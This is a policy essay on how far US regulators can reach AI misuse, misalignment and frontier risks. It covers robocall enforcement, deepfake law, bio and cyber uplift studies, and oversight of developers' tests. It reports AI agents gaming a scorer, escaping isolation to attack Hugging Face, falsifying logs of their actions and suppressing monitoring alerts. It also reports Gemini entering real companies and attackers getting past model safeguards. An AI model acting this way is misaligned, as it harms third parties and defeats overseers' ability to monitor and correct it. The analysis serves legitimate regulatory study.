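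One of his examples is a workplace where software helps managers hire staff, plan shifts, track performance and decide whom to dismiss. Even if no single decision matters much, together they change who has power over whom. Another is a local newspaper that loses readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting without clearly copying any one article.

The newspaper example is a weaker objection to this part of the design, because the chatbot may be doing exactly what its developer wants, and an accurate summary is not a mistake. Better oversight of errors wouldn't settle whether the newspaper deserves payment, which is a question about copyright and competition. The workplace example is a stronger objection. If shift-planning software wrongly records when an employee can work and so gives her slightly worse hours every week, there may never be a single decision worth challenging.

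Google would reply that legislators can change the law. It wrote in June 2026 that the government can "draw on, and in some cases amend, existing laws" for widely used AI. For example, its proposals for children target a gradual harm by barring chatbots from promoting emotional dependency or using unpredictable rewards to keep children talking. A regulator could enforce the ban on such rewards by examining the product, without having to prove which conversation harmed a particular child.

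That answer works well where people already know which feature causes the harm. For other gradual harms, somebody first has to find the pattern, which requires records of many decisions and a legal reason to compare them. In lending, the disparate impact doctrine provided that reason, because a regulator could act on a thousand rejections even if no single one looked unlawful. The CFPB's amendment removed disparate impact from the bureau's rules just as lenders were using software for more of these decisions.

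## How well do sector regulators handle misuse of AI?

A regulator that finds a fault in an AI product can usually turn to the company that sells it, but a person who misuses AI may live abroad and may have no licence for the regulator to revoke. Existing agencies have still had some success against misuse where the law already defines the offence and the harm has to pass through a company they oversee, such as a phone network. They have much less power when somebody uses a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon.

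### Cloned voices on the phone

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, responded to one misuse of AI without needing a new law. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, suggesting that they save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid $150 for the recording. Within three weeks, the FCC ruled that a 1991 law on "artificial" voices in automated calls covers AI-generated ones. Callers therefore need consent before they use such a voice in most automated calls to mobile phones. Google had asked sector regulators for this kind of clarification.

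Punishing Kramer has been harder. CyberScoop reported that the FCC finalised a $6 million fine in September 2024 and would ask the Justice Department to collect it if he didn't pay. He refused. A New Hampshire jury then acquitted him on 22 criminal counts. In a separate lawsuit, a federal judge ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He said he wouldn't pay that either, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, settled with the FCC for $1 million.

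The FCC can investigate a cloned voice and fine someone like Kramer, but it relies on the Justice Department to collect if the person refuses to pay. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the commission's power to impose fines, but only because the person fined can have a jury trial before the government collects, as Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. One of the appeals courts in the dispute had reasoned that an FCC order doesn't compel payment until the Justice Department brings its own suit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026).

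It has much more leverage over phone companies. Each must describe in an FCC database how it deals with illegal robocalls, and must answer within 24 hours when investigators ask where a suspicious call came from. If the FCC removes a company from the database, other providers have to refuse its calls. The commission did this to eight companies on 13 November 2026 because they had ignored such requests, and it has removed more than 1,400 since January 2025, as Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, reported. Six days later it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, according to Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

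The FCC can do all of this without knowing which model cloned a voice. But the number of companies it removes doesn't measure how many scam calls still get through. Investigators traced 20 suspected illegal robocalls to one calling platform, Voximplant, after the FCC removed it from the database. Attorneys general from 49 states warned the FCC that scammers now use real or easily obtained numbers because faking a caller ID has become harder, according to National Law Review's *FCC and 49 State Attorneys General Dial Up Attention on Robocall Compliance* (2026).

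The consent rule may not last. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let political organisations call mobile phones with AI-generated voices without consent. According to CNA's *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls*, the group wants political speech treated like calls about package deliveries and doctor's appointments. It also thinks the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but an elections expert quoted in ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) thought the waiver could weaken a major deterrent. Without the consent rule, an enforcer would have to prove that a call was deceptive, which is harder than proving that the recipient hadn't consented. The FCC had still not decided on the petition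 on 26 October, about a week before the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *POLITICAL AI APOCALYPSE?* (2026).

### Fraud and the companies that make it easier

Fraud with a cloned voice was already illegal, as Google pointed out. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made it easier to punish with a rule that lets the agency seek financial penalties for impersonating governments and businesses. The rule covers a scammer who pretends to be from somebody's bank, but not one who clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for bail money, although that is still fraud. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply tools they have reason to know scammers will use. It had adopted neither proposal when the administration changed in January 2025.

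The FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service, shows how much the agency's view of toolmakers can change. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, because the service could turn a few words into a detailed product review with invented facts. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering its review tool. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, concluding that its complaint hadn't shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. By then the FTC's chairman was Andrew Ferguson, who had opposed the case as a commissioner.

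Both sides had a reasonable argument. A customer could use the tool to write up a genuine experience, and a rule against every product that can help someone lie would also cover word processors. But few people need thousands of detailed reviews, and regulating one company is much easier than finding each of its dishonest customers. In 2023 Google had asked governments to clarify this sort of liability, and the FTC did so twice, with opposite results.

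The FTC is now looking at another kind of intermediary, online platforms. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to update the impersonation rule, or take other action, because the way platforms optimise advertising may help scammers find victims, according to Newsroom America. A platform with offices in the United States is easier for the FTC to act against than the scammers who advertise on it, who may be anywhere. The FTC can move quickly against an American company. In October 2026, in a case that didn't concern AI misuse, a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics at the agency's request. The FTC (2026) accused the company of misleading victims of sexual blackmail.

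### Intimate deepfakes

Until 2025, federal criminal law did not directly address the sharing of intimate images without consent, according to Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Congress filled this gap with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images without consent, whether real or AI-generated, and this provision took effect immediately, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

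Platforms had another year to prepare for the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rules. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to let people request the removal of an intimate image, and to remove it and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026) enforces these rules and has set up a website for complaints. The act covers services that mainly host user content and those that routinely publish intimate images without consent. It excludes broadband and email providers, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*. Companies can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

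This is close to what Google recommended, because legislators found a gap in the law and gave an existing agency the power to enforce the new duty. The FTC started promptly. Before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 large technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet. Soon after the deadline, the agency sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to remove clothes from pictures of people. In September the FTC was still asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had ignored them. It is too early to tell whether the threat of penalties has changed much.

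The letters to the nudify sites also show a limit of the act. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that the letters accused the sites of having no process for requesting removal. A site could presumably add one and go on making the images. A site that only gives each image to the customer who ordered it might even argue that it isn't a platform under the act. The customer would commit a crime by publishing the image, but by then the harm has started, and the victim may not know that the image exists. Nudify apps had been downloaded 483 million times by April 2026, according to Legal 500, so removing images one at a time has a limited effect.

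Minnesota tried to ban nudify apps themselves. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick, a critic of both Musk and nudify apps, agreed on the technology blog Techdirt that the ban was far too broad and probably violated the First Amendment. A narrower ban might survive, but legislators would have to define the apps in a way that excludes ordinary image editors.

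### How much do models help with weapons and cyberattacks?

The offences so far are mostly old ones that AI makes easier to commit, but with biological weapons the worry is that a model will let people do something they otherwise couldn't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct public test of this, a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Half had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other half had only the internet.

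Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial couldn't rule out a large effect. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might cut a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than double it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

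Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with models got further on average, and a higher share of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

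The trial used models from mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off, so it measured what the models could contribute rather than how well their safeguards worked. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and models have improved since. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

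Models help much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without a model and more than 17% with one. The contrast between the two studies supports Guha and colleagues' argument that controlling laboratories and materials may do more good than controlling information. But it is only a reason to watch the physical steps closely, since nobody knows how long they will remain this difficult.

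A cyberattack requires no laboratory work. Anthropic reported in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes invented results, which the attackers had to check. These figures come from Anthropic alone, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to verify them.

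Models have since become much better at this. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Under the company's rules, a model is Critical if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

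OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release, strengthened its safeguards and at first restricted the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 59%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring that might detect someone who keeps trying. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and decided which safeguards were sufficient, and no sector regulator had to approve any of it.

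### Where can somebody stop an attack?

Somebody could prevent or punish an attack of this kind at five or more points, and the power to act is spread very unevenly among them.

| Stopping point | Who acts first | What federal agencies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer | CAISI can test it if the developer agrees; no sector regulator sets the safeguards |
| Monitoring of accounts | The developer | The FBI can investigate, but no sector regulator requires developers to look for misuse |
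| Purchase of DNA or dangerous materials | The supplier | Funding agencies can set conditions for researchers; health and agriculture agencies oversee laboratories that hold certain pathogens |
| The target's defences | The bank, hospital or utility | Sector regulators can often set security requirements |
| Prosecution | The Justice Department | It can charge offenders whom it can identify, and try those it can catch |

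The first two points depend almost entirely on the developer. In the espionage case, Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts, warned the organisations affected and contacted the authorities. A banking supervisor could have learned of attacks on banks, and a chemical regulator of attacks on chemical plants, but only Anthropic could see that the same customer was behind them. Neither regulator had any power over Anthropic's monitoring. The FTC could act against a developer that lied about its safeguards, but that would not require developers to have good ones. If a developer publishes a capable model for anyone to download, it can't monitor how people use their copies.

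DNA screening is the third point for biological weapons. Some companies make DNA to order, and many large suppliers voluntarily compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is legitimate. In 2024, under Executive Order 14110, the White House science office published a framework that told researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. Like procurement rules, the framework used the government's power as a customer, and it gave suppliers a good commercial reason to comply. But it didn't cover buyers without federal funding, who could go to a supplier that doesn't screen.

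In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revised framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. His AI Action Plan that July proposed stronger enforcement and a way for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. Neither the 2024 framework nor the plan allowed an agency to require every private supplier to screen. Google wants legislators to fill gaps like this in existing law, and a screening requirement would work whichever AI model a customer had used.

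Existing agencies have more authority over some of the materials themselves. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Agriculture Department before it may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The government has lost authority over chemicals, however. In July 2023 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security's programme for securing high-risk chemical plants expire, which ended the department's power to require security plans from them.

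Sector regulators are most useful at the fourth point, the target's defences. A hospital needs to keep its ventilators running during an attack, while a bank needs to stop fraudulent transfers, so knowledge of the field matters here as it does with mistakes. Since 2023 the FDA has been able to refuse a new internet-connected medical device if its maker lacks an adequate cybersecurity plan. Bank supervisors examine how banks protect their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency has had less success. In 2023 it told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued.

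Good defences also help against attackers whose model comes from abroad or has no safeguards. But Astra's rating shows how far these defences can fall short. A hospital can install every update on time and still be vulnerable to a flaw nobody knew about. Only the company that makes the browser or operating system can repair such a flaw, and such companies have no sector regulator comparable to the FDA. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, mostly advises private companies, so in this respect it resembles another hub.

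Prosecution usually comes after the harm is done. The United States has long had criminal laws against computer intrusion and biological and chemical weapons, and they apply whether or not the offender used AI. These laws may deter an American who expects to be caught, but they are unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service, whose staff will probably never appear in an American court.

### Google's remedies of 2023

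Google's white paper had three main remedies for misuse: clearer liability, more sharing of information, and "next-generation" trade controls. (It also suggested looking for ways to identify and block disinformation campaigns that use deepfakes, without saying who should do the blocking.)

Clearer liability would help most with fraud and deepfakes, if it covers companies as well as offenders. Lingo Telecom settled while Kramer refused to pay, and the Take It Down Act gives platforms a much clearer duty than general fraud law does. With weapons, a victim would find it very hard to prove what the model contributed. A developer could cite a result like that of Hong and colleagues and argue that the attacker might have done just as well with a search engine. An epidemic could also cause far more damage than any developer could pay for. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a weak substitute for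 checking a developer's safeguards beforehand.

Information sharing fits cyberattacks better. Google wanted governments and companies to share what they know about security flaws in AI, and about who is conducting economic espionage or attacking AI systems. Anthropic's warnings to the organisations under attack were useful in this way, and OpenAI has been reporting two flaws that Astra discovered to the software's maintainers. But both companies acted voluntarily, and another developer might keep an embarrassing case quiet. Phone companies must answer the FCC's tracing requests within a day or risk losing access to the network, whereas Google's white paper contained no comparable duty for AI developers.

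Trade controls target foreign threats, but a rule about who may buy access to a model works only if the seller can identify the buyer. The espionage group used Claude even though Anthropic already refused to sell it in China. A government ban would have added legal penalties, but Anthropic would still have had to find out who was behind the accounts.

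## Can sector regulation reach misalignment and frontier capabilities?

A bank supervisor gains power over an AI system when a bank uses it. But a misaligned system can do harm while its developer is still testing it, and a model can have a dangerous capability before any bank or hospital buys it. This suggests an argument against relying on Google's 2023 design for either problem:

1. A sector regulator's power over an AI system begins when somebody puts the system to use in the regulator's field.
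2. Misaligned behaviour and dangerous capabilities can arise earlier, in training, in testing or in the developer's own use of the model.
3. The hub may learn of them earlier, but it can only advise.
4. So nobody with power will act in time.

The premises are well supported, but the conclusion is overstated. State attorneys general and the Commerce Department have some power over AI developers under laws that cover every industry, and both used it in 2026.

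### Four powers

A regulator can reach a danger from an AI model if it has the power to require reports of it, test the model, stop the developer, or punish the developer afterwards. Health departments usually have all four powers over restaurants. Doctors report food poisoning to the department, which can inspect the kitchen, close it and fine the owner.

A regulator with only some of the powers it needs can be nearly helpless. If it can punish developers but can't require them to report problems, it depends on victims or journalists to find out what went wrong. If it can require reports but can't stop anything, it may be unable to prevent harm it knows about. Under Executive Order 14110, for instance, developers had to report alarming test results but could release the model anyway.

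Some sector regulators have strong powers before a product reaches the public. The FDA can demand evidence about a diagnostic program and keep it off the market, but only because its maker intends a medical use. The FDA has no authority over a developer's test of whether an unreleased model can break into computers, because that involves no medical use. If the model escaped and broke into a bank, the bank's supervisor could examine the bank's defences but couldn't order the developer to end the test.

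Sector regulators can still detect some misalignment. A bank supervisor, for example, can detect the biased lending software that Shah and colleagues count as misaligned. The argument applies to behaviour that starts at the developer, or that a system hides when it expects a check.

### The case for rules on developers

A month after Google's comment to NTIA, 24 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued for upstream rules in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They noted that not all of them endorsed every claim and that they weren't speaking for their employers. They thought sector-specific rules could be valuable but would probably leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed, and they based this on three problems.

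The *unexpected capabilities problem* is that developers may not know what their own models can do. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved suddenly. Users also discover abilities after release, as when they found that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. A regulator who watches a few safety-critical industries may therefore miss a danger that appears elsewhere.

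Researchers disagree about whether abilities really appear so suddenly, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge. But a developer can also overlook an ability that improves gradually, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task.

The *deployment safety problem* is that developers can't reliably control a model after release. Users find ways around its refusals, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant leak its user's data. Anderljung and colleagues add that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on context the developer can't see. This dependence on context partly supports Google's reliance on sector regulators.

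The *proliferation problem* is that models spread. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model that February, and within a week people had posted it on several websites. A thief can also steal a model before its release. Once anyone can download a dangerous model, a regulator can do little about it, which is a strong reason to act early. The researchers who describe this problem warn that their examples may not be typical.

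Their remedies closely match the four powers. Disclosure rules and whistleblower protections would help a regulator learn of dangers, and outside experts would test the models. A supervisory authority could punish developers who broke safety standards, and a licensing scheme could stop a release or possibly a training run. The researchers presented licensing as an option to consider and warned about overregulation. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model wasn't precise enough to use in law.

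In 2023 they thought existing models did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. That was reasonable for GPT-4, but it is out of date for cyberattacks now that OpenAI has rated Astra "Critical" under its own rules.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, joined the investigation.

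On 8 July OpenAI started experiments in which tens of thousands of agents had to exploit flaws in software. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had an impossible task, because of an error in the test, and were looking for ways to cheat. On 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

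The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended. METR doesn't know why so many ended at about the same time.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to intervene. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and its staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

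All of this happened in the developer's own tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concluded that the company's production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A rule about released products would probably not have helped, since the public version already had better protection than the test.

The Hugging Face incident was not isolated. In May 2026, METR had already published a study of the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from a test environment or covering their tracks. The count doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, but it is good evidence that they can do so before any sector regulator is involved.

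### Was it misalignment?

The July attack looks like misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires a system to knowingly act against its developer's intentions. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's spokesperson also called the attack "misaligned model activity", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

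Earlier coverage by Fortune (2026) was more doubtful. In July it suggested that the agents may not have considered what they did cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's evidence is better because it had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned, though the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable. But even an agent that doesn't want to harm anyone can be misaligned, because it can still act against its developer's intentions.

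California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejects the story of a rogue AI for another reason. He calls the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could be at fault for failing to contain an AI that did go rogue. Bonta's account is more useful to a regulator because a court can order a company to secure its tests without deciding why its agents acted as they did.

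### Gemini's three break-ins

Google had its own incident in May 2026, when its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test by the firm Irregular. Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from fictional companies but had internet access by mistake. One of the fictional companies shared its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to enter the real company's systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other two cases, it found login details in public online repositories.

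Google said the model believed the websites were part of the test and stopped before doing any further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If so, this was what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, because the cause was the faulty test and not the model.

Google didn't classify the behaviour as misalignment because Gemini had stopped each time, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. That is a weaker reason, because a system that knew from the beginning that it was breaking into a real company would be misaligned even if it stopped a minute later. The classification should depend on what Gemini had recognised when it guessed the password, and the public evidence on that comes from Google itself. In similar tests, Anthropic's Claude didn't stop when it realised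 that it was accessing real companies, ETV Bharat reported.

### Who knew, and who could act?

Outsiders learned of both incidents mainly from the companies involved or from the press.

| Who knew | Hugging Face attack (July 2026) | Gemini break-ins (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI had an alert about earlier activity on 27 June and linked the attack to its agents on 20 July | Irregular told the affected developers in late July |
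| The companies entered | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July | Google made sure they knew, on an unclear date |
| The authorities | Hugging Face told law enforcement in July | Google told authorities it didn't name, on an unclear date |
| The public | 16 July, and 21 July for OpenAI's role | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Google said it did not need to announce the Gemini incident because its safety checks had worked as intended. That may be fair for a single harmless error, but the same problem at Irregular had also affected tests for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. If Irregular or any of the four developers had been required to report the first case they noticed, a hub could have warned the others.

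The powers over the two tests were nearly the same:

| Power | Over OpenAI's test | Over the Gemini test |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | California's emergency office, for some severe incidents; attorneys general, once they knew what to ask for | The same bodies |
| To test | Nobody without OpenAI's consent; it invited METR and Redwood to investigate | Nobody without Google's consent; Irregular ran the test |
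| To stop | OpenAI; a court, after a lawsuit | Google and Irregular; a court, after a lawsuit |
| To punish | Attorneys general and the FTC, through the courts; prosecutors, if they could prove a person's intent | The same bodies |

No banking, medical or transport regulator had any of these powers. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, complained to The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that he couldn't be sure the July attack was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the same newspaper that a corner shop has to follow safety rules to sell a hot sandwich, while OpenAI could run thousands of agents without a licence or any oversight.

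METR's investigation shows how much outsiders can learn without legal powers. OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts, invited its researchers back twice when they needed more, and answered their questions. An attorney general with a subpoena might get less help, because the company would worry that a lawsuit would follow.

But METR worked on OpenAI's terms. The company chose the dates the investigation could cover, allowed the researchers on its premises for six days in total, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that none of the redactions were important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It stood by its findings, but admitted that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, a concern that a public inspector wouldn't have.

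### Should regulators wait for harmful outputs?

The Center for AI Policy also attacked Google's principle that regulators should focus on what AI systems produce. It asked whether Google wanted to leave new kinds of AI unregulated until they start killing people. One of its examples was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. Those predictions are harmless, but the same methods could help somebody find a new poison. Another was the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used first for innocent pictures and later for pornographic deepfakes of teenagers. The organisation was willing to wait for evidence of harm before regulating AI that produces misleading historical pictures, but not AI that might help build a weapon of mass destruction.

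Google could reply that its principle allows tests before release. This is a good answer to the AlphaFold example, since chemists could test whether such a system proposes poisons without letting the public use it.

Sector regulation is a weaker answer to misalignment. In the July incident, agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions because they thought the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. METR could also read the agents' reasoning, which helped it understand why they had joined the attack. An inspector who saw only the final answers would have missed most of this. The harm happened during the test, so a regulator who waited for the test result would have been too late to prevent the harm to Hugging Face.

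OpenAI's leaders once compared AI safety to road safety, where society made cars safe enough for widespread use with seat belts, better roads and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times. That approach is sensible for products already in use, but the July attack involved an unreleased system that broke out of its test environment.

### Laws against hacking and unfair business practices

Google's best reply to the original argument is that sector regulators aren't the only ones who enforce existing law. Laws against hacking, for example, apply in every sector.

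But hacking law fits misuse much better than misalignment. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent, and OpenAI said that "no human directed" the agents' actions. Unless a prosecutor could show that somebody at OpenAI intended the break-in, the statute might not apply to the most serious known attack by AI agents. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but it would have to pay for the case and prove its losses.

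Consumer-protection law has been more useful, because it concerns the company's conduct. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have violated state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

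On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and of creating a public nuisance with dangerous tests. The state wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its agents, secure its testing environments and give up any profits from the practices the state describes as risky, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

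The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. Bonta referred to 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation, but the order to change the company's testing would probably matter more.

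These laws let someone outside the company punish it and, through a court, stop it. The subpoena also lets California obtain information that OpenAI would prefer not to publish. But all of this came after the attack, and the investigation could begin only because the attack had become public. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint mentions that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. An attorney general can do little about a problem like that if the company finds it and doesn't disclose it.

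### What the federal government did

The federal government took up frontier models before the Hugging Face attack. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he had cancelled the signing of a similar draft in May after technology executives lobbied against it.

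The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers could voluntarily give the government access to them. NIST would only be consulted. The order applied specifically to frontier models and identified them by what they can do, as Google's 2023 passage on thresholds had suggested, but it did not include testing for misalignment.

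The order didn't give the government power to stop a release, and its text rules out using it to create mandatory licensing, although some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". The order also directed the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Such prosecutions would help against criminals but not against an AI agent that attacks without being told to.

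Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement anyway, under export law. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Amazon had reported that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, and gain abilities close to those of the more restricted Mythos 5. The department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model, and Anthropic shut off access for every customer. Anthropic called the workarounds simple and said that other public models had similar ones.

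By 30 June the department had lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. By using its power to stop a product, the government got a commitment to report future problems, but only from one company.

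Export control was the strongest power anyone used that year, and it took effect within a day. It is a cross-sector power because the law also covers machine tools and computer chips. It prevents foreign staff from using a controlled model, but American staff can presumably keep testing it. The Commerce Department could therefore make an internal test inconvenient but couldn't order the developer to contain the model.

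The government's handling of GPT-5.6 shows that gap. In June, OpenAI limited the model's release to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Altman didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". Within weeks, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were among those that attacked Hugging Face from inside an OpenAI test. The government had focused on who could buy the model, which did not address the risk from internal use.

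Another cross-sector measure is the FTC's investigation of several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which the agency confirmed in September. The FTC can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of its basic statute. A White House group has also been studying existing law across sectors, but a study doesn't give any agency new powers.

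### State laws on frontier models

California passed the first of the state frontier laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives assessments of these risks. So the law applies before anyone uses the model in a hospital or bank.

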